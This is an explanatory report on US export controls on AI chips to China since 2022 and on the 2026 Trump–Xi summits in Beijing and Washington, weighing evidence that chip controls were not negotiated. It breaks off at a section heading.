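# US chip export controls and the Trump–Xi summit in Washington, September 2026

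## What are US chip export controls, and how did they become an issue between Washington and Beijing?

US chip export controls are federal rules that bar companies from selling advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, to China without the US government's permission. The present system dates from October 2022. The Biden administration built it up, and the second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened it. At one point the Trump administration bargained with parts of the system to secure Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Much of the system was still in place when China's president, Xi Jinping, travelled to Washington for a state visit in September 2026.

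### How an export control works

An export control is a rule against selling certain goods or technology abroad without government permission, which is given as a licence. For most commercial products, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants or refuses the licence. BIS deals mainly with "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Relatively few exports of these items need a licence, according to a BIS overview. Whether a particular shipment needs one depends on what the item can do technically, which country it is going to, who will receive it and what they will use it for.

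The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the act covers goods made abroad if they contain more than a small share of US content. Since 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also applied its rules to some chips that foreign factories make with US software or equipment. This matters for AI because Nvidia, the American company whose chips are at the centre of the dispute, relies on factories in Taiwan.

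The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on the review policy BIS has set for that kind of item. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, and some lawyers describe this as an effective ban. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each sale separately and may grant a licence. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to send them controlled goods. BIS added Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that now makes Ascend AI chips, to the list during the first Trump administration.

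### Why AI depends on a few kinds of chip

Training an AI model requires an enormous number of calculations over an enormous amount of data. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so developers use AI chips, which carry out many calculations at the same time. Most of these chips are descended from the graphics processors in gaming computers. They also need memory that can supply data fast enough, so they use high-bandwidth memory, which is built in stacked layers. Because a large model runs on many chips at once, the links between chips have to be fast too. US regulators have at different times written rules about chips' processing speed, their memory and the links between them.

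Few places can supply the parts needed to make chips. CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan hold chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Restricting a few products can therefore slow a whole industry, but only if other governments cooperate or US law applies to companies in their countries.

Hunnicutt (2026) reported for Reuters in May that a lack of computing power had forced the providers of many Chinese AI models to ration access, and that Chinese chip factories were struggling to raise output.

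### What Washington says the controls are for

The official reasons are mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) argued that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, to commit human rights abuses and to surveil its citizens. A year later, officials put more weight on "military-civil fusion", China's policy of drawing on commercial technology for its armed forces. The main argument for controls that apply to the whole country is that a rule covering only military buyers will not do much if any civilian chip may end up in military hands.

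The controls also have a broader aim. At a briefing on the 2022 rules, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), BIS tied them to a speech by Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, who wanted the United States to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. That goal concerns the overall balance of technology, so it is harder to reconcile with the claim that the controls are narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the controls as intended both to restrict China's military uses of chips and to keep the US lead while slowing China's development of rival capabilities.

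Opponents of the controls, the best known of whom is Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that they deprive American firms of a huge market and push China to replace US technology sooner. Supporters answer that replacing foreign technology with China's own was already Beijing's policy. China did adopt a national plan in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030, eight years before the main US controls, but that doesn't settle whether the controls have sped the plan up.

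### The controls from 2022 to 2025

Before 2018, US companies could sell China a wide range of chip technology. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. The first Trump administration aimed its export controls mainly at particular companies, especially Huawei, and the Biden administration then extended them to whole classes of technology.

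On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced rules requiring a licence to sell China certain high-performance chips and the computers that contain them. The rules also restricted the equipment and expertise China would need to make such chips at home. BIS would by default deny licences to supply Chinese-owned advanced chip factories, and US citizens and companies now needed a licence to support production there.

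The rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, so the company soon designed the A800 and H800, which it could legally sell to Chinese customers. It cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The new chips were still useful, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded on 17 October 2023 with new rules, announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The rules dropped link speed as a test and added one for computing power relative to chip size, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. They also required a licence to supply controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so Chinese companies could no longer avoid the controls by buying through foreign subsidiaries. Nvidia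 then produced the H20, a weaker version of the H100 that kept fast memory and was well suited to running trained AI models. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory itself and added 140 companies and organisations to the Entity List.

The most ambitious rule never came into use. On 15 January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world that sorted countries into three tiers:

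- The United States and 18 partners would need no licences.
- Most other countries could buy chips up to a ceiling on total computing power.
- China, Russia and North Korea, among others, would face a presumption of denial.

The Biden administration's Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting or using chips through third countries. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement staff not to apply it. The administration argued that the rule would burden US companies and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier, and it promised a replacement.

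The Trump administration was still tightening controls on China, however. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 there would require a licence. The government said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future", Nvidia (2025) told investors. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the order also covered the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD. Nvidia eventually took a $4.5 billion loss on inventory and purchase commitments.

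The ban lasted about three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the national security control as part of a trade bargain: "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he told Reuters (Malay Mail, 2025), referring to an agreement to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths. He offered no details, and the reversal came only days after Huang had met Trump, so lobbying may have mattered as much as diplomacy.

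### The tariff war and the Busan truce

That bargain grew out of a tariff dispute. Early in 2025 Trump imposed new tariffs on Chinese imports, citing China's role in the US fentanyl crisis. The two governments kept raising tariffs on each other until the additional US tariffs reached 145% and China's reached 125%. In April China also began requiring export licences for several rare earths. China dominates the processing of these metals, and licensing delays soon disrupted manufacturers around the world.

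Talks in Geneva on 10–12 May brought the tariffs down to 30% and 10% for 90 days. Within weeks, Trump complained that China had broken the deal on minerals, while China objected to new American restrictions, according to the Oman Observer's *Timeline-Trump's trade war with China in 2025*. One of those restrictions came in May, when BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. After talks in London in June, China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets, and BIS lifted the software requirement in July.

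In a single summer, Washington had eased two technology controls while trying to restart rare earth shipments. Former US officials objected that earlier administrations had refused to negotiate over such controls. The Congressional Research Service cites an August 2025 *Financial Times* report that China also wanted the limits on high-bandwidth memory relaxed as part of a trade deal.

Tensions rose again in autumn 2025. The US introduced a series of new measures between August and early October, according to the risk analysis company RANE (2025). On 9 October, China announced much wider controls on rare earths that would apply worldwide. The next day, Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and US export controls on "any and all critical software", according to Deccan Herald.

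Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, their first meeting in person since 2019, and agreed to de-escalate their trade dispute for a year. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives the US account of what each government agreed to do.

China would suspend the October rare-earth controls and issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals. It would drop the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March, act against the export of fentanyl ingredients, and end its investigations of US chip companies. It would also buy at least 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years.

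The United States would cut its fentanyl tariff by 10 percentage points and keep its higher "reciprocal" tariffs on hold until 10 November 2026. It would also suspend for a year its measures against Chinese shipping and the affiliates rule, which extended export restrictions from listed companies to firms at least half-owned by them.

The affiliates rule is the only export control among the American concessions, which do not include the limits on AI chips. According to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025), Trump told reporters that he and Xi "did discuss chips", meaning Nvidia's general access to China, but not sales of its more powerful Blackwell chips. China was by then discouraging its companies from buying the weaker Nvidia chips that Washington had already approved.

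In December 2025, without any visible Chinese concession, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for a 25% payment to the US government. The H200 is much stronger than the H20, though a generation behind Blackwell. BIS changed its rules in January 2026 to allow such sales case by case.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by a US president since his own in 2017. Many observers expected chips to be near the top of the agenda. In the days before the summit, China's commerce ministry attacked the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and press allies to do the same. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined the delegation at the last minute, boarding in Alaska.

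According to the White House's fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm products a year, and would address US concerns about rare earth shortages. The two presidents also set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment for regular talks between their governments. The fact sheet does not mention chips, and it limits the Board of Trade to "non-sensitive goods", which would seem to exclude advanced chips.

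US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, one of the officials responsible for the talks, told Bloomberg TV on 15 May that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion at the bilateral meeting". He then said: "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting." He added that whether to allow imports of the H200 was a "sovereign decision" for China.

Trump gave a somewhat different account on the flight home. He told reporters that the H200 "did come up" and added, "I think something could happen on that" (Miami Herald, *China will open its market to AI chips from US*). Huang also acknowledged that officials from the two sides had discussed the chip, although he had not raised it with Chinese officials himself.

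These statements can all be true. Greer was speaking about US export controls and one meeting, while Trump was speaking about a product that his administration had already agreed to sell. Washington had by then cleared around ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s, but no chips had arrived because China had not approved the purchases. Trump said this was "because they chose not to, they want to develop their own". A conversation about the H200 could therefore have been about China's import decision, not a change to US rules. American chief executives could also have raised the subject. Taipei Times (2026) quoted Greer as saying that "15 to 17" of them had spoken about their companies' issues at the meeting between Trump and Xi on 14 May. No transcript is public, so this is only the most likely reading.

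In CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi called the summit's treatment of AI and chips "surprisingly muted" and saw little movement on either. Trump and Xi did discuss cooperation on AI safety. China announced afterwards that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI but gave no date, and the United States did not immediately issue a similar statement.

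The Beijing summit also left the future of the truce unsettled. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, argued that the summit's main purpose had been to reaffirm the Busan understanding, under which the US would add no major new controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and China would add none on minerals. As far as he could tell, the leaders had not done so. Asked about an extension, Greer said only that both sides were willing. On this view, China's most urgent interest was preventing new American restrictions rather than removing old ones. Edgard Kagan and Bonny Lin, writing in CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, similarly thought Xi wanted to extend the truce, gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls.

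At the state dinner on 14 May, Trump invited Xi to the White House on 24 September, to coincide with the United Nations General Assembly in New York. The one-year truce was due to expire on 10 November, less than seven weeks after the proposed visit.

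## What did Trump and Xi agree in Washington?

Trump and Xi extended the trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. They also backed lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The tariff cuts needed further decisions, and neither government explained in any detail how the AI arrangements would work.

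### The visit from 23 to 25 September

US and Chinese economic teams discussed AI as well as trade shortly before Xi arrived, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Officials had therefore probably settled part of the outcome before the presidents met.

Xi landed at Joint Base Andrews, outside Washington, on Wednesday 23 September. It was his first trip to the city in more than a decade, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump met him at the plane. No US president had greeted a foreign head of state there in over six decades, except for popes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the truce extension the same day.

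On 24 September Trump and Xi attended a military review in the White House Rose Garden, as pictured in ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). They held formal talks that day, followed by a state dinner. On 25 September they toured the National Archives, and Xi then flew home, landing in Beijing on the 26th.

### The two published accounts

The White House published its fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at about 11:30 p.m. Washington time on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), just under seven hours later. The two lists overlap, but they often describe the same result differently, and several items appear only in the American one.

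| Subject | Chinese foreign ministry | White House fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| The relationship | "Constructive" and based on "strategic stability" | The same formula |
| Tariffs | An "arrangement" for reciprocal cuts on $30 billion of goods | "Recommendations" for better tariff treatment of $30 billion of non-sensitive goods each way |
| Board of Trade | The two sides will establish it and take it forward, along with "other mechanisms" | Now operating, with a working group on farm trade |
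| Board of Investment | Not named | Now operating |
| Coal | Nothing | China plans to import at least 10 million tonnes in 2027 and again in 2028 |
| Rare earths | Nothing | The two sides continue to work on US concerns about shortages |
| Refined petroleum | Nothing | Trump urged Xi to increase production |
| Drugs | Joint investigations and dozens of arrests | Recent arrests, and a welcome for Chinese controls on two more fentanyl ingredients |
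| AI | An AI Dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents | The same two steps, under the name "super intelligence" |
| Iran | Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons | Iran can never have a nuclear weapon |
| Shipping | No country or institution may charge tolls on international waterways | The same |

The other Chinese points are more ceremonial. The two countries support each other in hosting the November summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC) and the December summit of the G20, a group of large economies. They recall that they were allies in the Second World War. The United States welcomes two giant pandas that China is leasing to Zoo Atlanta.

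After its eight points, the ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" and keep searching for the remains of missing American servicemembers in China. Both governments said they would speed up the work on crisis communication, according to the Associated Press report *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (Fortune, 2026).

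The Chinese list omits three things Washington wanted from Beijing: purchases of American coal, shipments of rare earths, and higher output of refined petroleum to steady world supply. China may still have agreed to the coal purchases, but because its own summary doesn't mention them, it would be easier for China to buy less or to dispute later what it had promised.

Xi raised Taiwan during the visit, but neither government's closing summary mentions it, as Sacks pointed out. None of the eight Chinese points concerns chips or export controls.

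### The extension of the truce

Without an extension, the Busan truce would have expired on 10 November. The Chinese list refers only to extending the "outcomes" of the talks in Kuala Lumpur, where negotiators had prepared the Busan deal, and gives no date. Bessent is the source for the length of the extension. He said it would allow more time to work on a potentially bigger trade deal, according to The Korea Herald's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts* (2026).

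The extension continues the tariff cuts and the Chinese promises made in Busan. It presumably also keeps the export restrictions suspended, including China's October 2025 rare-earth controls and the American affiliates rule, because the Chinese wording covers the outcomes of the Kuala Lumpur talks in general.

The two-month extension is short for an arrangement that originally ran for a year, but it suits the diplomatic calendar. Trump and Xi planned to meet at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November and at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, so the new deadline falls about four weeks after the second meeting. The extension gave companies that trade between the two countries certainty only until early January.

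### How the tariff cuts would work

The $30 billion is the value of the goods covered, not the tax importers would save, which depends on how far each tariff falls. A hypothetical cut of ten percentage points on all the goods would save $3 billion.

The arrangement applies to "non-sensitive" goods, which neither government regards as a security concern. The White House named farm goods, wood and cosmetics among American exports, and small appliances, toys and decorations among imports. Because China sells far more to the United States than it buys, $30 billion covers a larger share of American exports to China than of Chinese exports to the United States.

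The Chinese and American official texts differ on how firm the deal is. The Chinese ministry wrote of "reaching an arrangement" and said the two presidents had given instructions to carry it out. According to the American text, the two governments agreed on recommendations, so each would still have to change its own tariff rates.

In an interview on 25 September, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer promised more details on 28 September, but the tariff cuts were still not final almost two months later. Before Trump's trip to Asia in November, administration officials said it would bring no announcements under the Board of Trade, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described a "robust discussion" of trade but named no specific results. Reuters expected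 decisions on both the tariff cuts and the future of the truce to wait until the G20 summit in Miami.

The American wording has so far proved more accurate. In September the two sides had listed goods on which they intended to lower tariffs, but they had not set a date for the cuts to take effect.

### The two boards and the coal purchases

In Washington, Trump and Xi put into operation the two boards they had created in May, according to the White House. The Board of Trade has produced its first substantial work, the tariff recommendations, and has also set up a working group on barriers to farm trade.

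The Board of Investment has a vaguer task. The Korea Times describes it as a place for the two governments to discuss investment issues. Neither that description nor the official wording suggests the board could approve investments or overrule a national security review. Sacks noted that the Chinese list leaves this board out, but the phrase "other mechanisms" may cover it, so its omission is weaker evidence of a disagreement than the omission of coal.

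The most concrete new purchase in the American account is at least 20 million tonnes of coal over two years. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Trump-Xi Summit Scorecard*, the China specialist Bonnie Glaser wrote that Chinese purchases of soybeans had recently picked up but that sales of beef, sorghum and corn had disappointed. The summit produced no Boeing orders beyond those announced in May.

### The AI Dialogue

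According to both official texts, the AI Dialogue is for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits. It can't bind either government. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, wrote in *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) that binding rules for both countries were "currently off the table".

Bresnick credits the agreement to Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. The US Treasury, rather than a technology or defence agency, has since done most of the public explaining, even though the subject includes weapons and the testing of AI models. This is because the talks began as part of the economic negotiations. The two governments' economic teams had already discussed AI in September, which may be why both governments called the November session the "next" exchange when they had only just announced the dialogue.

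Bessent described the agenda more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. The dialogue would help the two countries reduce shared risks, avoid misunderstandings and share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods is a more practical goal than exchanging views, because a government can explain how it checks a model for dangerous abilities without handing over the model. But doing so could reveal what its models can do, which may limit how much either side shares.

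### Whether the November session took place

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" made by AI and once as covering only "major" military actions. The difference matters because armed forces can use AI for many decisions that fall well short of a major operation.

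It is less clear whether the dialogue itself met. The Korea Times had taken the promised November exchange to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and if that reading is right, the session took place. Bessent, however, described an understanding between two leaders, and the Reuters report of his remarks mentions no separate meeting of officials to compare testing methods or settle the details of the incident channel. On 17 November, two days before the presidents met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the talks as upcoming. The two governments appear to have kept their promise to discuss AI in November, but a working session of the dialogue remains unconfirmed.

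### The channel for AI incidents

The second AI agreement is a direct line for reporting incidents. Bessent said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. For example, a government might want to explain that a harmful act by an AI system was an accident, because the other government might otherwise assume it was an attack.

For the channel to work, officials would need to know which incidents to report, whom to contact and what should happen next. EconoTimes reported that by mid-November, the public statements had not settled who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The governments also had not made clear how serious an incident must be before one of them has to report it.

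Bresnick doubts that the channel will be of much use, because China struggles to share information and communicate during crises. This is a strong objection, since a warning line is only valuable if someone uses it in a crisis. But setting one up takes little effort, and the planned memorandum between the two militaries deals with a similar problem. Neither arrangement requires general trust between the two countries, only agreement that some accidents would be worse if nobody explained them.

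### "Super intelligence"

The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes the technology sound "fake", and has said that all US documents will use "super intelligence" instead. AI researchers usually use that term for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but the White House uses it for AI in general, so the name does not limit the dialogue to such systems.

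According to the fact sheet, both leaders agreed to use the term. But the Chinese ministry's list refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents", and Sacks observed that China had not adopted the new name. The Korea Herald reported that the ministry said in a separate statement that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term, a polite response that does not commit China to anything. The disagreement does no harm to the dialogue's work, but it is another case where the American text records a firmer agreement than the Chinese one.

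### The Geneva talks of 2024

The two governments had tried official AI talks before. President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to them in November 2023, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department represented the United States, and a senior foreign ministry official led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about US restrictions on their AI industry.

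Former US officials have said that China tied progress on AI safety to the lifting of chip controls. The Biden administration would not make that trade, and the Geneva meeting did not lead to regular meetings. Biden and Xi later reached one narrow understanding, agreeing in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The reports on the 2026 summit do not mention China demanding looser chip controls in return for the AI Dialogue. Sacks wrote that China still wanted the United States to ease its controls on the most advanced chips, but he presents this as a general aim, not a condition for the dialogue. The ministry announced the dialogue without conditions. Bresnick writes that Chinese officials suspect American talk of AI safety is a way to keep China in second place. This suspicion could make China a reluctant partner even if it never asks for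 chips in return.

The events of November also suggest that China did not strictly tie cooperation on AI to chip controls. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on China's access to AI chips. Three days later Xi still met Trump and, on Bessent's account, reached the understanding on military AI. If China had made its cooperation conditional, this would have been an obvious time to hold back. This is weak evidence, however, because a general statement about human involvement required China to give up very little. China might again make cooperation depend on chip controls if asked for detailed information about its models.

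One reason to expect a future link between chips and AI safety is that Bessent and He also negotiate over tariffs and rare earths, unlike the diplomats and security officials who ran the Geneva talks. Bessent and He could easily put chips and AI safety into the same bargain if their presidents wanted one.

### How analysts judged the results

Most of the American specialists who wrote about the summit in the following days thought it achieved little. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called the visit "pageantry and procrastination". Sacks saw Zoo Atlanta as the only clear winner and suggested that the summit might have been the least substantive meeting yet between the two leaders, with no consensus on the major geopolitical disputes and no progress on regulating AI.

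Glaser thought the summit did produce something, but that China gained more from it. In her view, Trump obtained some definite economic commitments, while Xi won a larger diplomatic and strategic victory. On rare earths, one of Trump's main goals, she found only a promise to keep talking.

Others saw more value in the new channels. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, argued that regular contact between officials and between the two militaries could make the relationship's stability "more durable and institutionalized" and less dependent on how well the two presidents get on. Some analysts considered the AI talks more important in the long term than the truce extension, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026).

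These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the critics mostly considered whether the summit had resolved any large dispute, which it had not, while Wang considered whether it would help officials manage those disputes. That depends on how officials use the new arrangements. The tariff cuts were still awaiting approval in late November, which supports the critics. The Shenzhen understanding suggests that the presidents at least kept AI open for discussion. Bresnick, who saw little progress, thought the best the dialogue could do for now was help each government understand the other's position on AI safety.

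## How do we know that chip controls were not negotiated?

The main evidence is an interview US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer gave CNBC on 25 September, the last day of Xi's visit. He said conversations about advanced chips were "not really happening in these negotiations". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had predicted this three weeks earlier, and neither government's list of results mentions chip controls. This is good evidence about the official trade talks, but much weaker evidence about what Trump and Xi said to each other in private.

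News reports often confused three different claims. *Not agreed* means only that the two governments made no deal about chip controls. *Not negotiated* means that officials didn't bargain over them, for example by offering looser rules in return for rare earths. *Not raised* means that nobody on either side mentioned them. This last claim is the hardest to establish because it covers every private conversation during a three-day visit.

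### Lutnick's forecast of 2 September

At a press conference in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September, after a G20 meeting on innovation, a reporter asked Lutnick whether Trump and Xi might consider easing technology export controls. "I don't think so," he replied, according to *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS. Lutnick said Trump had offered China the H200 and similar chips from AMD and others, but the Chinese had voiced concerns and had not bought them. "The president showed an olive branch, and it hasn't been taken up," he said, adding that the administration would "let it go".

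*미·중 정상회담서 '반도체 규제 완화' 빠질 듯⋯AI는 논의* (정, 2026), a Korean report based on CNBC's coverage, gives a softer version of Lutnick's statement, that easing the controls would not be a *main* topic. Under that version, it could still be a minor one.

His account of the chip offer fits other reporting. Stan wrote on 19 September that the licensed chips were still not moving (*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). Nvidia attributed less than 1% of its second-quarter data-centre revenue to H200 sales in China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). That figure leaves room for a few sales but suggests little Chinese interest in the chips.

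Still, Lutnick was making a forecast, and it was about what Washington would offer, not what Beijing would ask for. He cited China's reluctance to buy the H200, but that doesn't show whether China wanted access to better chips or to the machines for making its own. Hours before the leaders met on 24 September, *Trump, Xi head into Washington summit* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Korea Times, still listed looser restrictions on cutting-edge chips among the things Xi wanted from Trump.

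### The AI talks in New York

The talks on AI were an obvious place for China to raise chip controls with American officials, since it had linked the two subjects in Geneva in 2024. Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September. Newsday's *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report from that day, describes an American proposal for a system through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents.

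Greer later said that export controls did not come up in that conversation, according to *黃仁勳、蘇姿丰同桌川習！晶片管制卻從成果清單「神隱」* (彭, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk. His statement is useful because it covers talks outside the ordinary trade agenda. But the account is second-hand, because the article summarises a *South China Morning Post* report and paraphrases Greer instead of quoting him.

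### Greer's interview of 25 September

Greer spent most of the CNBC interview on ordinary trade, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026). "We're in a managed trade situation," he said. In managed trade, governments agree on which goods to trade and on what terms, leaving less to the market. Greer said the United States would send China farm products and medical devices and would receive consumer goods and other "non-sensitive" items. For some of these goods, the two governments had agreed to "leave those things to the side" in any future trade dispute or round of tariffs.

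The conversations he said were "not really happening" were about a small number of high-quality American chips that need export licences. He called these chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and described them as the way the United States stays ahead in AI.

The two halves of the interview are consistent. Since May, the Board of Trade's remit had covered only non-sensitive goods, and chips did not belong on a list of such goods.

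Greer also seems to have described a broader exclusion. According to 彭, he said that the week's trade talks left out all export controls that touch on national security, which would include those on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. That can't be quite right for every export control, because the truce extension presumably kept the affiliates rule suspended. So the two sides did not negotiate over chip controls, but they probably did not ignore export controls altogether.

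We have some reason to trust Greer, because he took part in the talks, he spoke within days of them, and Chinese officials could have contradicted him if he was wrong. But he had a political reason to say what he did. Two days earlier the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had complained that Trump had "negotiated away our export controls", as Roll Call reported, and the White House had rejected the charge. An American official would have wanted to say that the crown jewels were not for sale whether or not China had asked for them.

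The bigger limitation is that Greer's September denial, as quoted, covers only "these negotiations", meaning the trade talks, and not the leaders' meeting. He also said "not really", which is weaker than "not". His denial after the Beijing summit in May did cover the leaders' meeting, yet Trump recalled some talk of the H200. The September denial therefore leaves more room for a private exchange.

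The Korea Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer* (2026) and the Straits Times article are copies of the same Reuters report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

### What the silence of the official texts shows

Neither list includes chip controls, so the two governments announced no deal on them. This is also fairly strong evidence that they made no deal, because relief from the controls would have been one of the most valuable concessions Xi could have won.

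A secret promise to relax chip controls is unlikely, because the US tightened its chip rules in November. It is still possible, since Lutnick did not disclose the 2025 H20 bargain until weeks after the London talks.

The lists are much less informative about what the presidents discussed. Taiwan is the best comparison. *Trump-Xi summit begins with great fanfare but low expectations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, cites a readout from China's official news agency, Xinhua, saying that Xi urged the United States to oppose Taiwanese independence. Taiwan is on neither list, so a subject that is very important to Beijing can evidently be discussed without being listed.

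The White House fact sheet includes some requests that led to no agreement, such as Trump's appeal for more refined petroleum, but those were American requests. The White House would have had little reason to publicise a Chinese request that Trump turned down.

### What the press reports add

The fullest press account of the chip issue's absence was an article in the *South China Morning Post* on 27 September. Newtalk and the news site Guancha both summarised it, and the Phoenix portal (凤凰网) republished Guancha's Chinese summary as *芯片问题未随这对表亲上主桌，中国内功更强了* (2026). Judging by these summaries, the newspaper relied on the two official lists, Greer's remarks and interviews with analysts. Its conclusion is therefore mostly an interpretation of evidence we already have, rather than a new account from inside the talks.

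One of the analysts, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found the silence especially unusual because export controls had come up so often in Xi's talks with Biden. That history makes the silence more telling than it would be if nobody had expected the topic to come up. But Chan, too, seems to have been reasoning from the public record.

The claim became stronger as it was repeated. 凤凰网 first reports that chip controls did not *appear* to have been a *main* point of contention, then states a few paragraphs later that the issue was not raised. In the same article Paul Triolo, now identified as a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, speaks only of the two sides' relative silence. The two summaries also conflict. 彭 says the omission reflects a temporary stalemate, while the Chinese version says it may be too early to call it one. Neither summary is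 reliable enough to support an argument that depends on exact wording.

Other reporters made narrower claims:

- Kok and Lim (2026), in *Why the Trump-Xi summit in Washington could be considered a win*, wrote that the United States had not raised the prospect of easing chip controls, a "sore point" for Beijing. The Straits Times published their analysis more than an hour before its report on Greer's interview, so they probably reached this view without him. They did not say whether China had raised the subject.
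- 이데일리's *미중 회담서 빠진 반도체 합의…K메모리 '안도 반 긴장 반'* (2026), from the Korean business press, described controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment as an issue the two presidents left unresolved. That is compatible with a discussion that went nowhere.
- ChinaTechNews.com's *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) suggested that the short truce extension had pushed "technology restrictions" into the next round of negotiations, along with tariffs and rare earths.

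The last of these is hard to reconcile with Greer's statement that chips were outside the negotiations, rather than postponed. "Technology restrictions" may have meant only the affiliates rule and the other measures suspended under the truce. If it meant chip controls, Greer's remarks the next morning are better evidence because he was describing talks he took part in.

### Did Xi or Trump mention chips?

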